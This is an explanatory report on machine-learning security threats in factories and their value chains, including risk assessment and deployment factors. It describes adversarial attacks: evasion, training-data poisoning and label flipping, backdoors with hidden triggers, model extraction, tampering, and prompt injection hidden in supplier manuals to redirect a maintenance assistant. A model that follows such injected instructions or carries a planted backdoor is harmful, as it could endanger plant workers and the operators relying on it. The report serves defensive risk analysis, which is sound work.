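# Security risks of machine learning in Industry 4.0: which threats are generic and which depend on the deployment

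## Where is machine learning used in factories and value chains, and what counts as a security risk?

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one written by an engineer. Manufacturers use it to spot defective parts, predict breakdowns, tune processes and detect network intruders. These uses are part of Industry 4.0, a loose term for manufacturing built on networked machines and data. *TMAP* (2023), a study of threats to industrial networks, lists the main elements of Industry 4.0 as communication between machines, automation of repetitive tasks, machine learning and big data analytics.

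Security matters here because the models take data from physical equipment and, in some plants, send decisions back to it. Someone who makes a model produce wrong outputs may be able to spoil a product, stop a line or hurt a worker. Some ways of doing this work on almost any software that learns from data, but others depend on the particular plant, as does most of the resulting harm.

### The plant and its value chain

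Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes. An industrial control system (ICS) is the OT that runs an industrial process, and it consists of sensors, controllers, networks and supervisory software. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes these parts in detail. The basic unit of an ICS is the control loop. A sensor measures something, such as an oven's temperature, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a set point, the value the process should hold, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve or motor, makes the correction, and the sensor measures again. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes.

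The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer. Supervisory software runs above the PLCs. Engineers call it SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) when it covers scattered assets such as pipelines, and a distributed control system when it covers one site. Operators watch and adjust the process through screens called human-machine interfaces. A manufacturing execution system manages production across the site, and a database called a historian stores past process measurements. Many industrial models get their training data from the historian.

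OT used to be isolated and ran its own protocols on specialised hardware. Plants have since adopted ordinary computers, standard networks and remote access, and NIST warns that this leaves OT much less isolated from the outside world.

The connections also run between companies. A value chain is the set of companies that design, supply, make, maintain and use a product, together with the data and models they exchange. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, argued in *Industry 4.0 Cybersecurity* (2019) that smart manufacturing makes supply chains more interdependent, which broadens the impact of existing security weaknesses and creates new ones. It also found liability unclear, because an industrial device may contain parts and software from many vendors in several countries, making it hard to determine who should pay after an incident.

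Machine learning adds another supplier to the value chain, because most manufacturers do not build their own models. According to the OECD's *AI in manufacturing*, fewer than 2% of EU manufacturing enterprises developed AI in-house in 2024. About 6% used off-the-shelf commercial products, just over 4% adapted commercial or open-source software themselves, and 3% used technology from external developers. When an outside firm tailors a model to a plant, the plant may have to hand over sensitive data to train the model.

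According to the same figures, about 10.6% of EU manufacturers with ten or more employees used AI of any kind in 2024, up from 7% in 2021, but only 2.8% used it for production processes. Adoption was much higher in pharmaceuticals (26%) and electronics (25%) than in food processing (7%). These shares are probably higher now, since AI use across all sectors rose from 13.5% of EU enterprises in 2024 to about 20% in 2025, according to Eurostat data reported in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

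### From field devices to business networks

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, which includes only some factories. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it on 3 December 2025 jointly with the National Security Agency's AI security centre, the FBI, and the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers machine learning, large language models (the text-generating models behind chatbots) and AI agents, which are software that can take actions on its own.

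The agencies set out four principles:

- Understand AI, including its particular risks and how to develop it securely.
- Consider whether a given OT use justifies AI at all, and what it does to data security and dependence on vendors.
- Establish governance and testing.
- Build in human oversight and failsafes.

In its own summary the NSA (2025) put the second principle more bluntly: integrate AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.

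The agencies used the Purdue model, a long-established way of sorting industrial equipment and networks into levels, to show where AI is found in a plant. The table below follows theirs and gives one use for each level.

| Purdue level | What sits there | One use of machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators in contact with the process | Supplying data to train predictive models |
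| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices regulating a machine, cell or line | A small pre-trained model on the controller that flags anomalies |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, distributed control systems and operator screens for one process or line | A model that reads supervisory data for early signs of equipment trouble and alerts the operator |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Manufacturing execution systems and historians | Predictive maintenance from historian data |
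| 4 and 5: business networks | IT systems for business processes and decisions | Joint analysis of OT and IT data to detect threats |

The agencies call the Level 2 use "quality control", but their description is closer to monitoring the condition of equipment. Most manufacturers would take the term to mean inspecting products. For product inspection, the OECD describes image classifiers trained on labelled pictures of weld seams, castings or circuit boards to tell good parts from bad.

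Most machine learning at Levels 0 to 3 uses predictive models. Language models are mostly used in the business networks, where they may process data exported from the plant. CISA and its partners say that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT.

A model's level roughly indicates how quickly its mistakes can have physical effects. A maintenance forecast at Level 3 normally goes through a planner and a technician before anyone touches a machine. A model that helps with control at Level 1 may have no such human check, and the agencies urge caution with such systems because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

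The hint is only rough, because an industrial AI application rarely runs at a single level. Schieseck, Topalis and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Formal Model for Artificial Intelligence Applications in Automation Systems* that most such applications are distributed across the automation system. Sensors may record the data in one place while a cloud service trains the model in another and a controller runs it in a third. Schieseck and colleagues worked with industrial partners to draw up questions that good documentation should answer, including where the production data are recorded, where training happens and which communication path the model uses. A security analyst would want to start with the same questions, since each answer identifies a place where somebody could interfere.

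### The life of one model

CISA and its partners work through a fictional case that is useful for following a model from start to finish. An operator wants to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead, and so cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%.

*Data collection* comes first. The operator needs the generator's past sensor readings and maintenance records, and the data historian is the natural source for the readings. Failures are rare, so there are few examples to learn from. The OECD lists this scarcity and sensor noise among the persistent problems of predictive maintenance. Gathering the data in one place also creates a target, and the agencies warn that an intruder who obtains the data can plan a more precise attack on the process.

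*Labelling* means attaching the right answer to each example. Here an engineer would use the maintenance records to mark which stretches of sensor data came shortly before a failure. If a technician logs a repair under the wrong date, the model learns from wrong labels, and a saboteur could cause the same error on purpose. An anomaly detector can work without labelled failures because it learns what normal operation looks like and flags departures from it, but the data it learns from must really be normal.

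During *training*, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the historical examples. Training may take place on the operator's own machines, at a vendor or in a cloud. Pressures, voltages and flow rates are short-lived data in a plant, but the agencies note that a model trained on them may retain them in statistical form for much longer, which matters to a company whose process settings are a trade secret.

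Before deployment, the agencies want the system tested on separate equipment, in increasingly realistic set-ups with real hardware in the loop as it matures. In a companion example, the maintenance model has read-only access to OT data and produces recommendations. A statistical check looks for outliers in its predictions, and a log records its inputs and outputs. The only risk the agencies name in the generator case itself is replacing equipment too early, though many operators would worry more about a failure that the model misses.

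*Retraining* follows because plants change. A model loses accuracy as new data stop resembling the data it learned from, a problem known as drift. For example, Schieseck and colleagues observe that replacing or recalibrating a sensor may disrupt an AI application even when the data get better overall. Automation systems last for decades, so an operator who relies on a model should expect to retrain it many times. Each retraining repeats the earlier steps and gives attackers another chance to tamper with them.

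### Threat, vulnerability, consequence and risk

A risk analysis quickly goes wrong if it uses "threat", "vulnerability", "consequence" and "risk" interchangeably, as people do in conversation. A threat is something that could cause harm, such as an attacker corrupting a model's training data. A vulnerability is a weakness the attacker can exploit, such as a default password on the plant's data historian. The consequence is the harm done if the attack succeeds, such as scrap, downtime, an injury or a leaked recipe. Risk combines the probability of the event with the size of the consequence.

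In the scheme that NIST suggests, an analyst rates how likely somebody is to attempt the attack and how likely the attempt is to do harm, then looks up the overall likelihood in a grid. A "very high" chance of an attempt with a "very low" chance of harm gives an overall likelihood of "low". The analyst judges severity separately. NIST contrasts an outsider scanning an internet-connected system, which is very likely and does little damage, with a hostile state disrupting a supply chain, which is unlikely and severe.

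The severity scale also varies between organisations. Under NIST's sample thresholds, a loss above 25% of revenue or a death on site counts as high impact, but NIST expects organisations to adapt the thresholds to their industry. For example, the sample rates an outage of up to a day as moderate, and NIST notes that some organisations might rate it as high. Two plants can therefore be right to record different risks for the same stoppage.

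Security is also distinct from safety. Security protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and systems. Functional safety, as CISA and its partners use the term, concerns physical harm to people or property, and it depends on safety-related systems operating correctly. Theft of a process recipe is a security failure that need not endanger anyone, while a model that drifts until it misses an overheating bearing is a safety problem even though no one attacked it. An intruder who disables a system that keeps people safe, or feeds it false data, creates both kinds of problem. Security measures can also reduce safety. A login delay that is harmless in an office could stop an operator from acting in an emergency, and NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable.

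### Generic and deployment-dependent threats

A generic threat is a kind of attack that is possible against almost any system that learns from data, because such a system has training data that somebody could corrupt, accepts inputs that somebody could alter, and gives answers that somebody could learn from. A deployment-dependent threat exists, or matters, only because of facts about a particular plant or value chain. For example, if a vendor retrains a plant's model and sends updates over a remote connection, an intruder at the vendor has a route into the plant that would not exist if the plant trained its own model and had no such connection.

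NIST uses a related concept, the "predisposing condition", for a property of an organisation, its processes or its systems that makes a harmful event more likely. The vendor's remote connection is an example. A predisposing condition need not be a defect, so the connection belongs in the analysis even if it is properly secured and commercially sensible. However, the concept covers only likelihood, and plants also differ in what happens after an attack succeeds.

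Suppose a model monitors the temperature of an electric motor and warns of overheating. An attacker who can alter the readings can make a hot motor look cool, so the model gives no warning. Changing a model's input to get a wrong answer is a highly generic attack, and the technique does not depend on what the motor drives. If the motor drives a ventilation fan in a packing hall, it burns out and the hall gets stuffy until an electrician fixes the fan. In a chemical plant, the same motor might pump coolant around a reactor, and its failure would let the reactor heat up. How dangerous that is depends on details of the plant, such as whether a backup pump starts automatically and whether the vessel has a mechanical relief valve, which opens under pressure regardless of the software.

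## Which threats apply to almost any industrial machine learning system?

In the case of the overheating motor, the attacker altered readings on their way to a trained model. Attackers can also corrupt the training data, replace the model's file, overload the model, or query it repeatedly to infer how it works or what data it was trained on.

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (March 2025), is NIST's current taxonomy of these attacks and the standard reference on them. It treats predictive AI, which outputs labels or numbers, separately from generative AI, which produces content such as text. Vassilev and colleagues classify each attack by when it happens, what the attacker can access or change, what the attacker knows, and which security property the attacker wants to break. The property may be integrity (the outputs are right), availability (the answers arrive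 in time) or confidentiality, which researchers in this field usually call privacy.

The table covers the same questions for eight kinds of attack. Its last column gives the condition each attack requires.

| Attack | Attacker's goal | Access needed | Life-cycle stage | Property harmed | Precondition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | A wrong output for a chosen input | The input, or the object that a sensor measures | Use | Integrity | Outsiders can influence inputs |
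| Poisoning | A trained model that makes errors | Training records or labels | Data collection, labelling, training, retraining | Integrity or availability | Outsiders can influence training data |
| Backdoor | Wrong outputs on cue | Training data and later inputs, or the training code | Training, then use | Integrity | As for poisoning, and the model can learn an extra rule |
| Model extraction | A working copy of the model | Sending inputs and reading outputs | Use | Confidentiality | Outputs reach the attacker |
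| Inference about training data | Facts about the records behind the model | Outputs, or the model itself | Use | Confidentiality | The model retains traces of its data |
| Tampering with model files or software libraries | A model or program that does what the attacker wants | Write access to files or code | Training, delivery, updates | Any of the three | The model runs as replaceable software |
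| Denial of service | Late answers or none | Sending inputs | Use | Availability | Each answer takes computing time |
| Prompt injection | A language model that follows the attacker's instructions | Text that the model reads | Use | Any of the three | A language model reads outside text |

### Evasion

A very small model can show how most of these attacks work. Suppose a maintenance model takes one input $x$, the vibration of a bearing in millimetres per second, given to one decimal place. Its output $f_t(x)$ is 1 ("worn") if $x$ is at least a threshold $t$, and 0 ("healthy") otherwise.

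Training means choosing $t$. The plant has records of three healthy bearings, which read 1, 2 and 3, and three worn ones, which read 7, 8 and 9. The training algorithm chooses the threshold that misclassifies the fewest of these bearings. If a range of thresholds does equally well, it chooses the middle of the range. Every threshold above 3 and up to 7 sorts all six bearings correctly, so the algorithm chooses $t = 5$.

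Evasion is a search for a small, allowed change to an input that changes the output:

$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta} |\delta| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_t(x+\delta) \neq f_t(x)$$

Here $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the reading, $|\delta|$ is its size, and $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker can make. The formula describes the smallest change in $\Delta$ that flips the model's answer.

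Suppose the model flags any reading of 5 or more, and the attacker can shift a reading by up to 1 in either direction without anyone noticing. A bearing in early wear reads 5.8. The smallest change that prevents an alarm is −0.9, which lowers the reading to 4.9. The same attacker cannot hide a bearing that reads 6.4, because that would take a change of −1.5.

An inspection camera supplies thousands of numbers instead of one, so $\delta$ becomes a list of changes, one for each pixel, and $|\delta|$ measures their combined size. The attacker can alter the input in far more ways, and changes too small for a person to see can together change the output.

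In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model and can calculate which input changes move its output fastest. In a black-box attack, they see only the model's outputs and have to experiment. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also build a substitute model, work out an attack on it and try that attack on the real model. This often succeeds because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between classes.

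The realism of an evasion test depends mostly on $\Delta$, the set of allowed perturbations. Methods that work on images fail on network traffic if they produce traffic that could not exist, so researchers had to develop methods that respect the rules of the data. Vibration signals are also constrained, because a real bearing can produce only some sequences of readings.

The formula also describes a more sophisticated attacker than many plants will meet. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing website detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without solving any optimisation problem.

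No existing defence removes the threat. The best-known one, adversarial training, adds altered inputs with their correct labels to the training data. It makes a model harder to fool but usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, and it takes a lot of computing. Researchers have also broken many published defences with stronger attacks. Widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptographers can give for some ciphers.

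### Poisoning and backdoors

A poisoner works one step further back. They cannot set the threshold, but they can influence the records from which the algorithm chooses it. That makes poisoning a two-level problem:

$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} A\big(t^*(P)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad t^*(P) = \arg\min_t L(t;\, D \cup P)$$

$D$ is the honest training data, $P$ is the set of records that the attacker adds, and $\mathcal{P}$ contains every set they are able to add. $L$ is the number of mistakes that a threshold makes on the combined records, $D \cup P$. $\arg\min_t L$ is the threshold that makes $L$ smallest, again taking the middle of any tie, so $t^*(P)$ is the threshold that the plant ends up with. $A$ measures what the attacker gains from that threshold. The plant solves the inner problem to minimize mistakes, and the attacker solves the outer one, which requires predicting how the plant's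 algorithm will respond to each possible $P$.

Suppose the attacker can add one false record of a "healthy" bearing, with any whole-number reading. They want the model to miss three bearings in early wear, whose readings will later be 5.2, 5.8 and 6.4. Without the false record, the model's threshold is 5, which catches all three.

| Reading in the false record | Threshold after training | Early-wear bearings missed |
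|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 6.5 | 3 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | 5 | 0 |

The most extreme false records don't move the threshold. To classify a "healthy" bearing at 9 correctly, the algorithm would have to get all three worn bearings wrong, so 5 remains the best threshold and the false record counts as one mistake. The most damaging false record is the plausible one at 6, just below the real worn bearings. An engineer might also notice an obvious outlier, but would probably miss a reading of 6.

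An attacker who can change labels may not need to add any data. Relabelling the worn bearing at 7 as healthy moves the threshold to 7.5. This is called label flipping. For two classes, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as replacing a label $y$ with $1-y$. The attacker needs access only to the maintenance log, not to the sensor.

Some poisoning attacks degrade the whole model, and plants have a fair chance of noticing them because accuracy drops on ordinary test data. Targeted poisoning, like the attack on the early-wear bearings, affects a few chosen cases and leaves average accuracy almost unchanged. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against.

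A backdoor is even more selective, because it changes the model's output only when the input contains a trigger. In BadNets, a 2017 experiment that both surveys describe, researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as a class they had chosen. The model handled ordinary images normally but put any image with the patch into that class. The attacker therefore needs access twice, first to insert the backdoor and later to present the trigger. Somebody who controls the training code can insert a backdoor without touching the data, which is a risk for a plant that pays another firm to train its model.

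The bearing model is too simple to have a backdoor because it treats all readings above the threshold alike. If it also took in the machine's speed and could learn complicated rules, it might learn to classify a worn bearing as healthy whenever the speed is exactly 1,111 revolutions per minute. A test set without that speed would not reveal the backdoor. Zhao and colleagues point out that large neural networks have enough capacity to memorise poisoned examples while still performing well on clean ones.

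Poisoning is difficult because the attacker has to reach the training process. The documented cases mostly involve models that kept learning from public input. Microsoft took down its Twitter chatbot Tay within a day of launching it in 2016, after users had taught it to post abuse. Spammers sent Gmail millions of messages to try to retrain its filter. Factories seldom train models on public input, but they do retrain them to keep up with drift, and researchers have shown that attackers can poison industrial intrusion detectors through this retraining.

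### Extraction and inference about training data

Anyone who can send readings to the bearing model and see its answers can find its threshold by repeatedly halving the range. They try 5, then 2.5 or 7.5 depending on the answer, and so on. If readings run from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1, seven queries are enough to learn exactly which readings the model flags and so copy it perfectly.

Attackers cannot extract larger models so completely. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that exact extraction is impossible in general, and that even finding a model with identical behaviour can take an infeasible amount of computation. But attackers usually need only a copy that performs about as well as the original, which is useful to a competitor and lets an attacker practise attacks. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* describes a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's security testers copied an internal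 model that allocated cloud resources. They found inputs that the copy mishandled, then used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused.

Attackers can also learn more when a model's output is more detailed. For example, a screen that reads "worn, 92%" reveals more than a red lamp that only signals wear. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, distinguish an attacker who sees only a model's decision from one who also sees its confidence in each possible answer.

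A model can also leak facts about its training data. Suppose an outsider knows that $t = 5$ and how the algorithm chose it. They also know that the healthy and worn readings do not overlap, and they have every record except that of the mildest worn bearing. The threshold lies midway between the highest healthy reading, 3, and the missing one, so the missing reading is 7. Researchers have used this kind of attack, called data reconstruction, to recover a training record from a neural network under the similarly generous assumption that the attacker already had all the other records.

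In membership inference, the attacker learns only whether a given record was in the training set. The standard example is a medical study of a rare disease, where taking part reveals a diagnosis. Knowing that a particular bearing was in the training set seems of little use to anyone. Property inference, which reveals facts about the training set as a whole, seems more relevant to manufacturers. For example, a customer might want to know what share of a supplier's past batches failed.

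Differential privacy, the strongest mathematical protection for training data, limits how much any single record can affect what an outsider learns, but it does not stop anyone from copying the model.

### Tampering, denial of service and prompt injection

An attacker with write access to the bearing model's file can change the 5 to 50, and the model will then never flag a bearing. This requires no knowledge of machine learning. With larger models, the attacker can alter the stored parameters, hide ordinary malware in the model file, or modify a software library that the training program uses. In one published attack, researchers made a model worse on classes they chose by manipulating only the random numbers used during training. Such interference is hard to rule out afterwards because training involves randomness anyway. Vassilev and colleagues cover malicious changes to a model but leave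 attacks on the surrounding computers to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies, although an OT engineer needs to consider both.

The simplest way to deny service is to send a model more inputs than it can handle. A subtler method is the energy-latency attack, in which the attacker chooses inputs that make a neural network use unusually large amounts of time or power. The attacker only needs to be able to submit queries. The bearing model would be immune to energy-latency attacks because comparing two numbers takes the same time whatever the numbers are.

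Prompt injection applies to language models. These models receive instructions as text and also read text from other sources, so an attacker can write something in a document that the model treats as an instruction. For example, if a maintenance assistant summarises suppliers' manuals, somebody could hide a sentence in one manual telling it to leave out a safety warning. If the assistant can also place orders or change settings, a hidden sentence could cause it to do so. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a study of insurance for AI, cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", his term for the most dangerous combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside.

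### How generic are these threats?

Evasion, poisoning and tampering come closest to being generic threats, because they target inputs, training data and stored parameters, which every learned model has. However, if an engineer trains a model once from a locked archive and never updates it, an attacker who arrives after training cannot poison it.

Other attacks apply broadly only within a particular class of systems. Extraction requires an attacker to read the model's outputs, and a small model inside a controller that only adjusts a valve may not report them. An intruder could try to infer the outputs from the valve's movements, but would have to observe the plant. Backdoors require a model flexible enough to learn an exception to its normal behavior. Prompt injection requires a language model, so it does not apply to most of the predictive models at Purdue Levels 0 to 3, but almost all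 assistants that read outside documents are exposed to it.

A generic threat may still be hard to carry out. White-box evasion, for example, is possible in principle against nearly any neural network, but few outsiders will ever have a complete copy of a plant's model. Analysts should still check every model for all eight kinds of attack, because ruling one out depends on a fact about the system, such as that nobody outside the control room can read its outputs, and the next software update may change that.

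### How many threats are there?

The number of threats depends on the catalogue. The index to Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy has 16 entries for predictive AI and 20 for generative AI. It groups attacks by goal, so some appear more than once. Model poisoning, for example, has separate entries under availability, integrity and supply chains.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a much more detailed catalogue called ATLAS. It consists of tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage of an attack, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. The May 2026 release has 16 tactics and 101 techniques (MITRE, 2026). CyberDefenders counts about 170 techniques with sub-techniques included, and 57 case studies. ATLAS covers preparations for an attack as well as the attack, so "Poison Training Data" and "Publish Poisoned Datasets" are separate techniques. Most of its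 tactics come from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, so it is useful for tracing how an intruder might get from a stolen password to a model. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) rates ATLAS's coverage of tampering with models and their supply chain as the most comprehensive among the catalogues it reviewed.

The longest of these lists, apart from ATLAS with its sub-techniques, is in a diploma thesis from the St. Pölten University of Applied Sciences in Austria. *A comprehensive study about the current challenges in securing AI systems* (Jilch, 2021) gathers 157 risks and threats from sources including ENISA, Microsoft, MITRE and NIST. It sorts them into ten groups, nine of which follow the parts of a machine learning system from raw data to output. The tenth, "system-wide and broad concerns", takes up more than two-fifths of the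 list's pages. Three groups (raw data, dataset assembly and datasets) cover the data before training starts, and an attacker could poison it at any of these stages. An industrial analyst may well want that much detail, since different people usually look after the sensors, the historian and the finished dataset.

However, a count of 157 does not mean ten times as much danger as a count of 16, because the lists count different things, and Jilch's combines risks with threats. ATLAS also keeps growing, from 66 techniques in September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025) to 84 by November (*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*). Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE has moved to monthly releases. Nearly all the techniques that MITRE added in September 2025 concern language models and AI agents, so that month's additions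 did not mean more danger for a factory whose only model was a vibration classifier.

### Why a catalogue cannot rank risks

Ranking threats requires a likelihood and a consequence for each one. ATLAS helps somewhat with likelihood. Since September 2025, MITRE has assigned each technique a maturity level: "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. An analyst with little time could reasonably start with the realized techniques. But the levels record what has happened in any setting, and most of the evidence comes from outside manufacturing. According to *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), ATLAS relies on documented attacks and does not cover potential new ones. It could therefore omit an attack on process control that no one has reported.

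Threat catalogues also don't specify the consequences of an attack. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) argues that an engineer can identify membership inference in ATLAS but has no way to convert it into an expected loss. Vassilev and colleagues decline to say how much risk is acceptable because the answer depends heavily on the application.

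Engineers can run software toolkits that try many evasion methods on a model and report how often each succeeds. Bitton and colleagues argue that these toolkits cannot measure risk because they do not account for where the model is deployed or what access an attacker would have. Conventional security tools show which files an intruder could change, but they do not distinguish training data from other files, even though changing training data could alter decisions on machines the intruder never reached.

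The order of priority can reverse between two plants that use the same catalogue of threats. If one plant retrains its model every night on labels that contractors type in, and the model contains nothing secret, poisoning belongs near the top of its list and extraction near the bottom. Extraction should come first for a plant that trained its model once, from a sealed archive of process settings that competitors would pay for, and lets customers query the model online.

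## Which facts about a deployment change the risk?

Eight questions cover most of the facts that can make an attack on the same model serious at one plant and minor or impossible at another:

- Who can write to the training data and labels?
- How often does the plant retrain the model?
- Who can alter the model's inputs, physically or digitally?
- Which inputs does the process physically allow?
- Does the model give advice or commands?
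- What independent check follows?
- How soon would an error show?
- Who else receives the output?

An analyst can test whether a fact about a deployment matters for a particular model by keeping the model the same, changing only that fact, and checking whether an attack becomes possible or impossible, or whether the harm from a successful attack changes. If neither changes, the fact probably doesn't matter for that attack.

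Suppose the training records for the bearing model with its threshold of 5 are kept in a locked archive. If a contractor types in the labels instead, label flipping becomes possible. If the records stay in the archive but an alarm now stops the machine automatically instead of sending a technician to look at it, no new attack on the model becomes possible. But an attacker who raises a healthy bearing's reading can now halt production, whereas before they would have caused an unnecessary inspection.

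### Training data and retraining

A poisoner can add or change only the records they have write access to, and people with that access may work for another company. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, quote a practitioner who relied on a partner firm's employees to label training data. The labellers felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work, which harmed the models.

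For a follow-up survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access. About 72% said outsiders had no access to the training data, and 7% said anyone did. But at least 42% of those who kept outsiders away from their training data took some of it from public sources, where someone could tamper with it before they collected it. The equivalent for a factory might be test reports from a supplier or fault codes that customers send back.

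Nearly half of the respondents also took a model from a third party and trained it further on their own data. An attacker who puts a backdoor in the original model doesn't need access to that data.

How often a plant retrains its model determines how soon corrupted data take effect. A false record does nothing until the next retraining, so an engineer at a plant that retrains once a year may have months to find it. With nightly retraining, the record can change the model by morning, and an attacker who sees the result can adjust the next record. However, frequent retraining also repairs the model sooner once somebody deletes the record, and it makes a stolen copy less valuable. Three respondents to the 2022 survey dismissed model theft because they replaced their models so often.

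### Inputs and the physical process

A supplier's worker could alter the model's input without touching a computer by polishing over a crack before a casting reaches the inspection camera. An intruder on the plant's network could alter the image after the camera takes it. Better network security would help against the intruder but not the worker.

Only 4% of the practitioners in the 2023 survey gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, which white-box evasion requires. About 35% gave outsiders enough access for black-box evasion. The number of queries allowed also mattered. Of the practitioners, 36.5% allowed outsiders none, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% set no limit. Grosse and colleagues compared these limits with 11 published black-box attacks, of which only two worked with fewer than 100 queries. A limit just below 100 would have blocked the other nine,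 and it would hardly affect a plant whose customers check a few batches a week. However, it would not stop an attacker who practises on a substitute model.

The process also limits which false inputs are believable. Suppose the plant rejects any bearing vibration reading that differs from the previous hour's by more than 0.5. An attacker who takes over the sensor when it reads 5.8 cannot report 4.9 next, because that is a drop of 0.9. But an attacker who took over at 4.5 can keep reporting 4.5 while the bearing wears out, without ever failing this check. To detect this, the plant would need to compare vibration with something else that changes as a bearing wears, such as temperature.

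Physical limits protect a plant only if someone checks readings against them, because a model will usually produce an output even for an impossible reading. Attackers may also need to understand the process to stay within those limits. About 38% of the respondents relied on a domain expert to build their system, and Grosse and colleagues suggest that an attacker might need similar knowledge.

### Advice, commands and checks

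A model that gives commands is riskier than one that only gives advice, because a person can catch bad advice before anyone acts on it but may have no time to catch a bad command. Doran (2022), in *Security and Safety Aspects of AI in Industry Applications*, argued that neural network classifiers were suitable only for giving advice, because their rate of passing faulty products as good was commonly between 0.5% and 5%.

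Some companies have nevertheless connected AI to their control systems. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, surveyed industrial organisations about AI in 2026. *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that 26% of the operational AI deployments in the survey could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Respondents did not know whether another 26% could. These deployments typically combine an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor's equipment, and no single party documents whether the combination can send commands. When nobody knows, an analyst should assume that it can until somebody has tested it.

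CISA and its partners recommend that plants push data out to AI systems instead of giving those systems persistent access to the OT network. A model outside the plant can then only provide advice, unless it has another route into that network.

An independent check can make even an AI system's command to a controller fairly harmless. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report, recommends placing several checks between the two: rejecting set points outside the equipment's limits, capping how fast they can change, flagging anything outside the normal operating range, and having a person approve safety-related changes. Each catches different errors. Suppose an oven can safely reach 220 °C and the resin inside it cures at 180 °C. A check on the equipment's limits protects the oven but accepts a set point of 195 °C, which ruins the resin. A check on the normal operating range could catch that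 error.

The check also has to be independent of whatever the attacker controls. A second model that reads the same falsified sensor may well make the same mistake. Doran proposes running a second classifier on the frequencies in a signal, alongside the usual one that works on its amplitude, and using one to constrain the other. That might expose some digital tampering, but both classifiers would still depend on the same camera. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to compare a model's output with other sensors and with what they can see, hear and feel. This is much cruder, but staff can still hear a grinding bearing when an intruder on the network has falsified the sensor data.

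### Delay and other recipients

The harm from a hidden error often grows with the time before anyone notices it. If a line makes $r$ parts an hour, a share $d$ of them is defective, and an attack makes the inspection model miss every defect for $T$ hours, the number of bad parts that get through is

$$N = r \times d \times T$$

If a line makes 600 parts an hour and 2% are defective, the model misses 12 bad parts an hour. If the next workstation tests every part within ten minutes, two bad parts get through before somebody notices. If the first sign is a customer's complaint six weeks later, and the line runs 80 hours a week, 5,760 bad parts get through, and they may already be inside other companies' products.

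Plants can be slow to notice even ordinary attacks. In a SANS survey of 696 practitioners about industrial cyber incidents in general, respondents caught only 41% of incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in 2024 and 2025, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026). Manipulation of a model could easily take longer to find, because engineers may attribute the errors to drift.

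Finding the error also helps less if the plant cannot run without the compromised system. A plant that loses only a maintenance model can cope much more easily than one that loses its central control software. Only 15% of the practitioners said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours without that software, and 40% did not know.

When others receive a model's output, they may be able to copy the model from its answers, and they may act on its mistakes. For example, if a customer stops testing deliveries because the supplier's model has already approved them, a defect the model missed is likely to travel further before anyone finds it.

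### Attacks that need two facts

An analyst who changes one fact about a deployment at a time can miss an attack that requires two. For example, an attacker who plants a backdoor through the training data must also be able to present the trigger later. In the 2023 survey, 6.6% of respondents said outsiders could reach their training data, but only 4.7% said outsiders could also submit inputs.

The answers may also have to come from different departments. IT staff probably know who can log in to the historian, while process engineers know how fast a furnace can safely cool. In a Cisco survey of more than 1,000 industrial decision-makers, 43% reported limited or no cooperation between IT and OT, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity is now the price of admission for industrial AI* (2026).

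### Generic and specific threats and consequences

A threat can be generic while its consequence is specific to one plant, or the other way round. A generic consequence is one that almost any business could suffer, such as the cost of restoring a system.

| | Generic consequence | Plant-specific consequence |
|---|---|---|
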